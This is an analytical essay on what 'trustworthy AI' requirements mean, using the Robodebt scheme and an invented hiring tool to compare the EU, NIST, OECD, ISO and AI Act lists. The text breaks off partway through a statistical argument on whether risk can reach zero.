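# Risk-free trustworthy AI: what the requirements mean, how they are put into practice, and whether risk can reach zero

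## What trustworthy AI means and why it is demanded

Policymakers and researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" for AI systems that deserve to be relied on because the systems and the people who run them meet stated technical, ethical and legal requirements. Most lists of these requirements include transparency, accountability, robustness and human oversight.

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes it as a belief that the other party will act in one's interest, combined with an acceptance of being vulnerable to what that party does. Trustworthiness is whether the thing relied on deserves that attitude. People can trust a system that does not deserve it, and they can also refuse to trust a system that does.

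The phrase entered policy on 8 April 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a body of independent advisers to the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group wanted AI to comply with the law, respect ethical principles, and be robust both technically and in its social setting. It divided this aim into seven requirements, which the next section compares with other lists. It defined trustworthiness itself rather loosely, writing of trust in both the technology and the organisations around it. Some later writers have aimed higher, and a 2023 review has "risk-free" in its title.

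Advocates of trustworthy AI usually argue that untrustworthy systems hurt people, that the public will not adopt systems it distrusts, and that the law requires AI to be trustworthy. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

### Risk terms and an invented hiring tool

An invented example illustrates the terms, and later sections return to it. An employer uses software that ranks job applicants and shortlists the highest-ranked. It handles 10,000 applications a year, 6,000 from people in group A and 4,000 from people in group B. In group A, 30% of applicants are qualified, compared with 20% in group B. In both groups the software shortlists 70% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. These figures give the following yearly counts.

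| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Qualified, shortlisted | 1,260 | 560 | 1,820 |
| Qualified, rejected | 540 | 240 | 780 |
| Unqualified, shortlisted | 420 | 320 | 740 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 3,780 | 2,880 | 6,660 |

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Here the hazard is a model that scores some good applications too low, and the harm is that a qualified person loses the chance of a job. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. The table shows that a qualified applicant has a 30% chance of rejection, which amounts to 780 people a year. Severity can't be read from the table because it varies between applicants. Rejection does little harm to someone with two other offers and a great deal to someone who has been out of work for a year.

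Residual risk is the risk that remains after the people in charge have applied their controls. Suppose recruiters re-read some of the rejected applications and reinstate some of the 780. The residual risk is the chance that a qualified applicant is still wrongly rejected, weighted by the harm that rejection would cause. Someone with the authority to do so must then decide whether that risk is acceptable.

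### Preventing harm: the Robodebt case

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automation to claim money back from people on welfare. A Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. The following account of how the scheme worked comes from the preface and overview by the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

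The welfare department had long compared the income that recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office, and treated a mismatch as a reason to look closer. Each year staff picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, checked them, rang the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. In May 2015 the government adopted a budget package that it expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars (A$) over five years, mainly through the new scheme. The department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years with as little staff involvement as possible.

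The new procedure worked like this:

1. The software compared the employer's figure for the year with the income that the recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not answer, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly over the fortnights of the period, which was often the whole financial year.
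4. Wherever the averaged amount was more than a recipient could earn in a fortnight before losing benefit, the software treated the difference as an overpayment. The department then raised a debt, in many cases with a 10% penalty on top.

The error is in the third step, as a hypothetical case shows. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and receives benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. She declares everything correctly. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, so on paper she earned A$500 in every fortnight she spent on benefit. If the benefit starts to shrink at earnings below A$500, she appears to owe money that she was entitled to receive.

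Australian law did not allow this. The Social Security Act 1991 tied entitlement to what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and the social services department's own lawyers had pointed out the problem in late 2014. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have foreseen that most people would end up with an averaged debt. The department nevertheless rolled out the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online programme. The letters deliberately omitted the compliance division's telephone number to push people online, and the debt notices did not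 explain how the amount was calculated.

Averaging continued until November 2019, when the government stopped using it as the sole basis for a debt and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish one. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion of debts. It also paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* reports that the scheme cost the Commonwealth a net A$565.2 million rather than saving money. Counts of the people affected range from about 433,000 in *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, to 526,000 in the Eureka Street article.

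The human harm was greater than the financial harm. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* recounts that mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts gave evidence to the Commission, which was confident that there had been other such deaths. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, and NACC (2026) announced on 11 March that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one had intentionally misled officials during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. NACC found too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution.

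Robodebt is strong evidence for the first argument on severity, because an automated system with no effective check did grave harm to a great many people who could hardly defend themselves. It is weaker evidence about which requirements would have helped. Robodebt involved no machine learning and applied a fixed rule that officials had chosen. The software had faults (it sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and counted some earnings twice when employers' names did not match), but the main harm came from the rule working as intended. An engineer who tested only whether the program averaged correctly would have passed it. The scheme lacked a legal basis, an explanation that people could follow, and staff with the time and authority to look at a file.

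Robodebt also had safeguards on paper. The Ombudsman investigated and in April 2017 said he was satisfied with the scheme's rules. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts based on averaged income, but the department corrected only those cases and continued the scheme. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, concluded that the best protection is a strong ethical culture and working systems of accountability inside institutions, which no list of requirements can supply by itself.

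Robodebt's victims knew that something had happened to them because they received a demand for money, and within months newspapers were widely reporting their stories. By contrast, the 780 qualified applicants whom the hiring tool rejects each year get the same letter as the 6,660 unqualified ones, so most will never suspect an error.

### Winning adoption

The second argument is that people take up technology they trust and hold back from technology they distrust, so anyone who wants the benefits of AI has to make it trustworthy. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of medical imaging, where AI could do much, but doctors' and patients' lack of trust has slowed its spread, as have regulatory and legal obstacles. They report a similar problem in manufacturing, where ordinary users cannot follow how the models reach their results.

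Gallup published the newest large international survey of attitudes to AI in September 2026. It questioned about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults voiced positive feelings than negative ones in 34 countries. Trust, however, varies widely between countries, according to Gallup's own *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), and Begeek describes confidence in the results of AI as low. In the United States, 68% of daily AI users said they were worried.

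Figures on trust itself come from a slightly older survey, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The team, from the University of Melbourne with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025, as the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* sets out. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* lists the main results:

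- 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems.
- 66% used AI regularly.
- 66% relied on its output without evaluating whether it was accurate.
- 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it.

The first two figures fit badly with the adoption argument. If 66% use AI regularly and only 46% are willing to trust it, then at least 20% of all respondents use it regularly without being willing to trust it. The share is probably higher, since some of the 46% will not be regular users. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reported a Gallup comparison of countries in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. If fear kept people from using AI, we would expect the opposite.

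These survey results need careful reading, because a person may worry about what AI will do to jobs or society and still consider its answers reliable. Comparing countries is also difficult, and Lau and Nugroho (2026) warn in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy in one country can confuse people in another. Most importantly, the surveys record what people say about themselves at one point in time, so they cannot show how many more people would use AI if they trusted it more. The adoption argument may well hold for a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, where a few sceptical doctors can block the purchase. It looks weak for general use by the public, because people have started using AI anyway.

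The other two figures raise the harder question of whether more trust would be a good thing. Most employees who use AI admit that they do not check its results before using them at work, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. They act as if they trusted the system completely, even if they tell pollsters otherwise. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) adds that about half of respondents do not feel they understand AI, or when and how it is used, so many of them are poorly placed to judge when to check its results. A campaign to raise trust among such users without changing the systems would most likely lead to more mistakes.

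Afroogh and colleagues point out that too much trust leads people to misuse a technology, while too little leads them to leave a useful one alone. Trust should therefore match what a system deserves. Robodebt shows the harm that undeserved trust can do. After the Ombudsman declared himself satisfied, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, dismissing the well-founded doubts of journalists, academics and a Senate committee. When the truth came out, the damage spread well beyond the scheme, and *Accountability and justice* describes recipients as less willing to deal with government services or to trust them. Because their distrust was justified, the department should respond by improving its conduct rather than by reassuring them.

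### Meeting legal duties

For a company that builds or uses AI, the third argument can be sufficient by itself. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classes recruitment software as high-risk. Both the firm that develops and sells the applicant-ranking tool (the "provider") and the employer that uses it (the "deployer") therefore have legal duties under the Act. Regulation also has broad public support, with 70% of respondents to the Melbourne survey thinking that AI needs it.

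A legal duty to make AI trustworthy, though, depends on other reasons for wanting it. Legislators impose the duty to prevent harm or encourage adoption, so the legal argument is only as good as those aims. A system that complies with the law may also still not be trustworthy. The 2019 expert group required trustworthy AI to be ethical and robust as well as lawful. Some critics of EU law charge that it treats a system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable, an objection that bears on how much risk may remain.

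Australia's ordinary social security statute made the Robodebt scheme illegal from the first day, so no special law on AI was needed. The scheme still ran for four years because the people who knew of the legal problem kept quiet about it and those who should have asked did not press hard enough. A legal duty prevents harm when somebody has to show compliance and somebody else can check it.

Many of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) follow from this. The Commission recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and attach any legal advice about it. It also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people could seek review of a decision and read a plain account of how the process works, and independent experts could inspect the rules and algorithms.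 The Commission also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. According to the NACC, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers reject the assumption behind all of this, that a machine can sensibly be called trustworthy. They distinguish trust from reliance. A man who lends his car to a friend expects her to look after it and presumes that she wants to, for reasons that are not purely selfish. He will feel betrayed if she wrecks it through indifference, whereas if the brakes fail he may be furious but will not feel betrayed by them. On this view, trust is appropriate only towards someone with motives or duties, and everything else is at best reliable.

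Mark Ryan's 2020 paper *In AI We Trust* applied the argument to AI by examining the main theories of trust. One theory defines trust as a well-grounded prediction that the other party will perform. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan held that the theory describes reliance rather than trust. Other theories require that the trusted party feel goodwill or that others can hold it responsible, and AI meets neither requirement. Ryan also worried that talk of trustworthy machines draws attention away from the people who build and use them.

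One could answer that some kinds of trust apply to objects. The philosopher Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts her rope stops thinking about it and attends to her next move, and this doesn't require the rope to have a motive. But this account leads critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI" to argue that trusting an AI system either makes no sense, if trust means what it means between people, or makes sense but is irresponsible, if it means no longer asking questions. The people in charge of a system that sorts human beings should never stop asking questions about it. A recruiter who trusted the applicant-ranking tool in this way would have no occasion to discover the 780.

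Defenders of the term have tried to answer its critics by giving it a less demanding meaning. They propose that a system is trustworthy if its outputs give people good grounds for belief, and they judge those grounds by the system's record. For example, if an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a model is right in 990, the model's answer has the better grounds when the two disagree about a patient.

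Paul Humphreys objects that the kind of errors matters as well as the number. He imagines a man who is nearly always right about which pictures show cubes, but who occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. One such answer would shake our confidence in all his others. Image-recognition models make mistakes of this sort. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, and a model then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. We share other people's typical weaknesses and allow for them without thinking, but we have no such feel for the weaknesses of a model.

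This argument seriously weakens the idea that a percentage can certify a system. It goes too far if it is meant to rule out measurement, since testers can look for strange errors, record how severe they are and give the worst ones more weight, as the definition of risk requires. But testers can still miss strange errors that nobody thought to look for, and a good score on ordinary cases does not protect against those.

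Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues offered a more promising defence in 2024. They argue that trustworthiness in AI need not copy trustworthiness in people. It can mean reliability together with features that people value for moral reasons, such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Trustworthiness in this sense depends on how the system functions and does not require the machine to have goodwill. Ryan could reply that this is still reliance with more conditions attached, though the conditions would be worth having under either name. Only a decision about how to use the word "trustworthiness" seems able to settle that disagreement.

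Another reply accepts that the machine is a tool and places trust instead in the people and institutions that design, deploy and supervise it, because they have motives and duties. Most citizens could then ignore AI, much as airline passengers ignore maintenance schedules, provided that someone competent is doing the checking. Robodebt fits this view well. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, Nataliya Ilyushina blamed the people who misjudged what the machine could do, rather than the machine.

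The functional reply calls for requirements on the software, and the institutional reply calls for requirements on its operators. Anyone who has to judge a system can easily combine the two, since the definition at the start of this section covers both. The institutional reply also requires that institutions deserve trust. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of adults in the United States trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In Australia, the Ombudsman was the kind of supervisor a busy citizen would want to rely on.

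## Choosing a list of requirements

Most people who set requirements for an AI system adapt one of the hundreds of lists published by governments, standards bodies and researchers.

The most influential list is probably the one in the European expert group's 2019 guidelines. The group derived seven requirements from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). *Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2023) keeps the same seven and explains what each one means, why it matters and how to implement it.

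In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, released a voluntary framework, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Its chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. According to the notice that now precedes the framework, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

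The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted five principles for AI in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The revision added passages on misinformation and environmental sustainability, subjects that the American government now wants NIST to cut.

ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It gives examples of relevant characteristics instead of a fixed list.

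Unlike the other lists, Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act are law. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Academic reviews have produced further lists. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) lists six requirements drawn from the literature and discusses them using 183 publications. *Towards Risk-Free Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Alzubaidi, Al-Sabaawi and colleagues, 2023) lists nine.

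### The lists side by side

In the table below, "yes" means that the topic appears in a list's headings or, for ISO/IEC, among its examples. "Within" means that the topic is covered under another heading. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues share a column with the EU guidelines because both use the same seven requirements.

| Topic | EU guidelines; Díaz-Rodríguez | NIST | OECD principles | ISO/IEC | AI Act, Articles 9–15 | Kowald and colleagues | Alzubaidi and colleagues |
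|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | yes | within safety | within human rights | as "controllability" | yes | yes | yes |
| Transparency | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | within explainability |
| Explainability | within transparency | yes | yes | no | within transparency | yes | yes |
| Accuracy | within robustness | within validity | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Robustness | yes | within validity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
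| Safety | yes | yes | yes | yes | within risk management | background | no |
| Security | within robustness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | within privacy |
| Privacy | yes | yes | yes | yes | left to other law | yes | yes |
| Fairness | yes | yes | yes | no | within data | yes | yes |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes | yes | within documentation | yes | yes |
| Social and environmental wellbeing | yes | no | yes | no | no | background | no |
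| User acceptance | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Binding in law | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

Transparency, robustness, human oversight, accountability and security appear in every column in some form, so all of these lists provide roughly the same starting headings. A list's omissions matter more to a practitioner, because people tend to check only the items on their list.

Apart from user acceptance, which only one list includes, social and environmental wellbeing is the requirement the lists most often omit. Kowald and colleagues treat it, along with safety, reproducibility and data governance, as an overarching aspect that underpins the other six requirements, and they urge developers to commit to it. But they define each of the six and describe how to meet and evaluate it, and they do none of this for the overarching aspects. A company that copied this structure could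 easily end up supporting safety without testing for it.

NIST's list has the advantage of making "valid and reliable" the basis for the other characteristics. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements of its intended use. For the applicant-ranking tool, this means checking whether the score is related to an applicant's ability to do the job. A tool could protect applicants' data, explain its scores and treat both groups alike, yet still rank people by a measure that does not predict job performance. The EU guidelines place accuracy under robustness, where readers may miss it, and the OECD principles do not mention accuracy.

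The ISO/IEC definition has the opposite problem to a long list, because almost anything fits it. Its best feature is the word "verifiable", which rules out promises that nobody can check. Its weak point is the word "stakeholders", because someone has to decide who they are and whose expectations take priority. In Robodebt, ministers expected savings, while welfare recipients expected correct decisions. An employer expects the hiring tool to produce a shortlist quickly, but a rejected applicant expects somebody to have read the application properly.

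The AI Act differs from the other lists in content as well as legal force. Most of the lists name values, while several of the Act's articles require the provider to run a risk management process, write documentation and build a system that keeps logs. An inspector can check whether a log exists far more easily than whether a system respects human autonomy. However, a provider can produce all the required documents for a poor product.

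### One word for several things

Two lists can use the same heading for different requirements. In NIST's framework, transparency concerns how much information is available to the people who interact with a system. Article 13 of the AI Act, also about transparency, requires the provider to inform the deployer. The hiring tool's provider could satisfy Article 13 by giving the employer an excellent manual, even if it told applicants nothing. The Act's provisions on applicants are outside the seven articles, so anyone who read only those articles would miss them.

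The term "robustness" is similarly ambiguous. Alzubaidi and colleagues observe that most robustness research concerns resistance to deliberately altered inputs, such as the panda photograph that a model labelled a gibbon, and that many writers use the word only in this sense. NIST treats such attacks as a security issue and uses "robustness" to mean the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances. If a company has separate teams for robustness and security, each may assume that the other is testing for altered inputs.

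"Accuracy" and "robustness" also overlap in the list by Alzubaidi and colleagues, although NIST warns that the two can conflict. Alzubaidi and colleagues write that accuracy reflects robustness, and that an accurate system copes with errors and gives the same output for the same input. That description covers robustness and reproducibility, which have their own entries in the list, but leaves out how often the system is right, which is the ordinary meaning of accuracy. An assessor who scored a system on all nine requirements would count some qualities twice.

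Even the word "user" can mislead. In discussing accountability, Alzubaidi and colleagues compare medical AI with recruitment software, an example they attribute to ISO. They say doctors, as users, are responsible for harm because they are experts and make the final decision. They say users of a recruitment system are not responsible because they cannot know why their application failed, so "users" here means job applicants. Most people in a human resources department would take the user to be the employer, as the AI Act does when it defines a deployer, and would conclude that they themselves are not responsible.

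Fairness has several precise definitions that can contradict each other. The hiring tool shortlists 28% of all applicants in group A and 22% in group B, but 70% of the qualified applicants in each group. It therefore fails a test that requires equal shortlisting rates for all applicants but passes one that requires equal rates for qualified applicants. A list that includes "fairness" without defining it doesn't specify which test the tool must pass.

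### The review with "risk-free" in its title

Alzubaidi and colleagues present their review as covering all the requirements for trustworthy AI. They compare it with 11 earlier publications, which they say each cover only some of them.

One review searched four scholarly databases for work published from 2018 to 2023 and found 1,570 records. It removed 216 duplicates, then excluded 316 records based on their titles and abstracts and 643 based on their full texts, leaving 395 studies. The review discusses nine requirements: explainability, accountability, fairness, robustness, acceptance of AI, privacy, accuracy, reproducibility, and human agency and oversight.

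The number 395 supports the list less than it seems to. All the requirements except robustness and human agency and oversight, seven of the nine, were search terms, each combined with "trustworthy artificial intelligence". The authors reasonably chose the terms on the advice of AI experts, but searching for fairness will turn up papers about it, so the results cannot show that fairness belongs on the list or that the list is complete.

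The comparison with earlier work is not wholly reliable either. It shows none of the 11 publications as covering reproducibility, but one of them includes it under robustness. That publication is the assessment list that the European expert group published in 2020 to help organisations check themselves against its guidelines.

More usefully, the review distinguishes three objects of trust:

- **Data** should be accurate, unbiased and of high quality, and should preserve privacy.
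- **The model** raises questions of explainability, robustness, accuracy and bias.
- **The process** covers how people verify the evaluation, compliance and consistency of the system.

This helps to locate a fault. Suppose the hiring tool learned from the employer's past decisions, and past managers overlooked good candidates from group B. The fault is then in the data, and a better model would only reproduce those managers' decisions more accurately. If nobody compared the tool's rejections with recruiters' own judgement, the process is at fault. Robodebt was largely a failure of process. Unfortunately, the review has a section on data but none on process.

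Some of the paper's advice on data is also doubtful. The paper says that AI models are mathematical and not themselves biased, but it lists "algorithmic bias", which a model creates or amplifies, as one of six kinds of bias. It also recommends disregarding missing, incomplete and inconsistent data. In hiring, this would mean discarding the records of people with gaps in their employment history, many of whom may have been ill or caring for children. By contrast, the AI Act requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative, according to the law firm CMS's summary of Article 10, and discarding such records can make the data less representative.

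The review also ranks the top three requirements for six fields of application.

| Field | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Privacy | Explainability | Fairness |
| Finance | Privacy | Accuracy | Explainability |
| Networks of connected devices (5G) | Privacy | Robustness | Accuracy |
| Construction robotics | Human oversight | Robustness | Accuracy |
| Medicine | Accuracy | Explainability | Fairness |
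| Environmental science | Fairness | Explainability | Accuracy |

It makes sense that priorities differ between fields, since a construction robot can crush somebody, unlike a school database. The paper's rankings are harder to defend because it describes no method for producing them. Its text on construction robotics stresses privacy and security, performance and robustness, and reliability and safety, but its table puts human oversight first and leaves out privacy. Accountability is not in the top three for any of the six fields, although the paper argues elsewhere that high-stakes uses have made it critical.

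Recruitment is not among the fields. The closest is education, where the paper suggests that AI could help select students for schools and universities. Applying the education row to the hiring tool would give privacy, explainability and fairness but leave out accuracy, the requirement that bears most directly on the 780 qualified applicants the tool rejects each year.

The paper has other faults that anyone who cites it should know about:

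- "Risk-free" appears only in the title. The authors never define it, and the text itself mostly speaks of reducing risk. They come nearest to the title when they claim that monitoring could have prevented a series of failures, including the Boeing crashes that killed 346 people.
- The list of requirements in the conclusion drops robustness, leaving eight.
- The abstract promises an example of trustworthy AI removing bias from human resources systems, but the paper doesn't contain one. Its two worked examples both concern medical imaging, one of them with X-rays of shoulders and the other with scans of COVID-19 patients.

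Requiring user acceptance is a more serious mistake, because it confuses trust with trustworthiness. A company can increase acceptance through advertising without changing the system. Most people in the Melbourne survey relied on AI output without checking it, so many systems would meet this requirement for the wrong reason. Acceptance is still worth measuring, since a good system benefits nobody if it goes unused, but it should be treated as a desired result and not as evidence that the system is trustworthy.

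### Counting documents

Another way to choose requirements is to count how often they appear in published guidelines. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) groups the contents of 84 documents into 11 principles. Transparency is the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. No principle appears in all 84. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) identifies eight themes in 36 prominent documents, and fairness appears in all 36. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) identifies 17 principles in 200 documents, and transparency is again the most common.

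New documents have continued to appear since then. By May 2026 the OECD's online navigator of AI policies, which includes the entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (OECD, 2026), drew on more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Academic work on trustworthy AI has also grown, from eight articles in 2017 to 147 in 2022 by Alzubaidi and colleagues' count.

These counts are good evidence of a shared vocabulary. An engineer in one country and a regulator in another will both expect to see transparency, fairness and accountability on a list, and anyone who omits one of them should have a reason. Shared headings at least help people find each other's documents.

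Documents that name the same principle can mean different things by it. Jobin and colleagues found that documents diverged on how to interpret the principles, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. The counts also depend on which documents the researchers collected and how they classified the wording. Privacy appeared in 56% of the documents in the 2019 count, 97% in the 2020 count and about 69% in the 2023 count. Interest in privacy is unlikely to have changed that much between counts.

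These schemes differ even in how they use the word "trustworthiness". The European guidelines use it to name their overall aim, while Corrêa and colleagues group it with reliability, safety and security as one of 17 principles.

A high count can also mislead because organisations copy each other's documents. The G20 group of large economies took its 2019 AI principles from the OECD's, so a researcher who includes both counts one opinion twice. The people who wrote these documents are also not a fair sample of the people whom AI affects. Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from African or South American countries, apart from the contributions of international organisations. Counts are therefore a weak reason for putting a requirement at the top of a list, or for leaving out a rare one such as sustainability, which only 14 of the 84 documents mentioned.

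Kowald and colleagues are more optimistic and write that the frameworks agree on four fundamental principles, despite differences in wording. They are probably right at that level of generality, because almost everyone who publishes a guideline opposes unfairness and harm. Disagreements start when someone has to decide what counts as a breach.

### Ethics washing

A company can endorse a vague enough list without changing anything, which critics call ethics washing. One of the best-known accusations came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the European expert group who had helped write its guidelines. On the day they appeared in April 2019, he attacked them in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* under the title *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*.

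Metzinger called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague. He wrote that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists and that industry was heavily represented. His own task was to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. According to Metzinger, the group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked him to take out the phrase "non-negotiable", and other members then insisted on removing the red lines. The published text contained only "critical concerns". He believed that companies promote debates about ethics to delay effective regulation. Even so, he thought the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world.

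The main reply is that the guidelines later shaped binding law. The preamble to the AI Act refers to them and repeats their seven requirements as principles. Article 1, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. Human oversight, transparency, robustness and data governance became duties for the providers of high-risk systems. The Act also restores one of Metzinger's red lines by banning social scoring, with fines for violations.

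This reply answers part of the charge. The guidelines did not prevent regulation, and they gave legislators ready-made headings. However, legislators had other models, particularly European product safety law, which already required manufacturers to assess risks and keep technical files. They might well have written much the same articles without the expert group. Some of the losses also remain in the Act. It does not apply to military systems, including autonomous weapons, and it leaves social and environmental wellbeing mainly to voluntary codes. As for delay, most duties for high-risk systems will apply more than eight and a half years after the guidelines were published.

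The reply also defends only lists that became law. The history of the AI Act doesn't support principles that a company publishes for itself with no measure, no deadline and nobody responsible for meeting them. A simple test of such a list is to try to describe a system that would fail it. "The tool treats applicants fairly" is hard to fail. But if a provider commits to shortlisting qualified applicants from both groups at rates within five percentage points of each other, anyone with the figures can check whether it has done so.

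### The choice for the applicant-ranking tool

The law determines which requirements come first for the hiring tool. National Law Review confirms that stand-alone systems used in employment remain in the Act's high-risk category after the 2026 amendments, with duties that apply from 2 December 2027. Articles 9 to 15 will bind the provider wherever it is based, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers in third countries that put systems on the EU market. An American firm that has followed the NIST framework will still have to comply with the Act if it sells the tool in the EU. The employer has separate duties as deployer, and data protection and equality law already bind it.

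The EU guidelines, the OECD principles, the NIST framework and the academic lists only guide. No authority will fine the provider for ignoring them.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. They are voluntary, but Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that following them brings a presumption that the system complies with the law. A provider that doesn't follow them must show by other means that it meets each article, so most will probably prefer the standard where one exists.

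Contracts can also make a voluntary list binding. If the employer's contract requires the tool to meet the NIST framework, the provider owes compliance to the employer, though not to the state. An employer that is a public authority must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, which a private firm using the same tool to hire staff would not normally have to do.

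The provider should therefore take Articles 9 to 15 as the core of its list and use the other lists to look for gaps. NIST's emphasis on validity adds the question of whether the score predicts success in the job. Under the EU guidelines, applicants need information as well as the employer, so the provider should also look at the parts of the Act outside these seven articles. Fairness needs its own entry because the core articles deal with it mainly through data quality, which does not guarantee equal results. The provider can leave out user acceptance. Environmental wellbeing probably needs only a brief entry for software that ranks 10,000 applications a year, although a provider with thousands of customers might decide otherwise.

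The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market, using metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the Act does not specify the thresholds. The tool shortlists 70% of qualified applicants and wrongly rejects 780 people. It passes if the provider's threshold is 65% and fails if it is 75%. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

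An employer that writes the NIST framework into its contract should name version 1.0 and attach the text. The current version lists fairness as one of its seven characteristics and explains it partly in terms of equity, one of the words the White House has told NIST to remove.

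## Whether the risk can be brought to zero

People who call an AI system "risk-free" may mean that it cannot cause harm, that it will not cause harm, or that someone can show it is harmless.

Doing no harm, being unable to do harm, and being provably unable to do harm are different things. Suppose the applicant-ranking tool discards a file without scoring it whenever the software cannot read the layout. This fault is simpler and much rarer than misjudging the 780 qualified applicants. If nobody sends in such a file this year, the fault will do no harm, although it could have. If the programmers have repaired the fault, the harm is impossible, even if nobody can prove it.

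It is easy to make an AI system harmless if it doesn't have to be useful. A driverless car kept in a garage will not hit anyone, and an employer that switches off its ranking tool will not lose any applicants to the tool's errors. But recruiters will then have to read all 10,000 applications themselves, and they make mistakes too. It is harder to say how close to zero the risk can come while the system does its job.

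### What a clean test can show

Suppose the provider runs 3,000 test applications through the tool and the tool scores every one. The fault could still be there. To calculate how common it could be, let p be the chance that the tool discards a file, and assume that p is the same for every file and that what happens to one file does not affect the others.

1. A single file gets through with probability 1 − p, so n files in a row get through with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
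2. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
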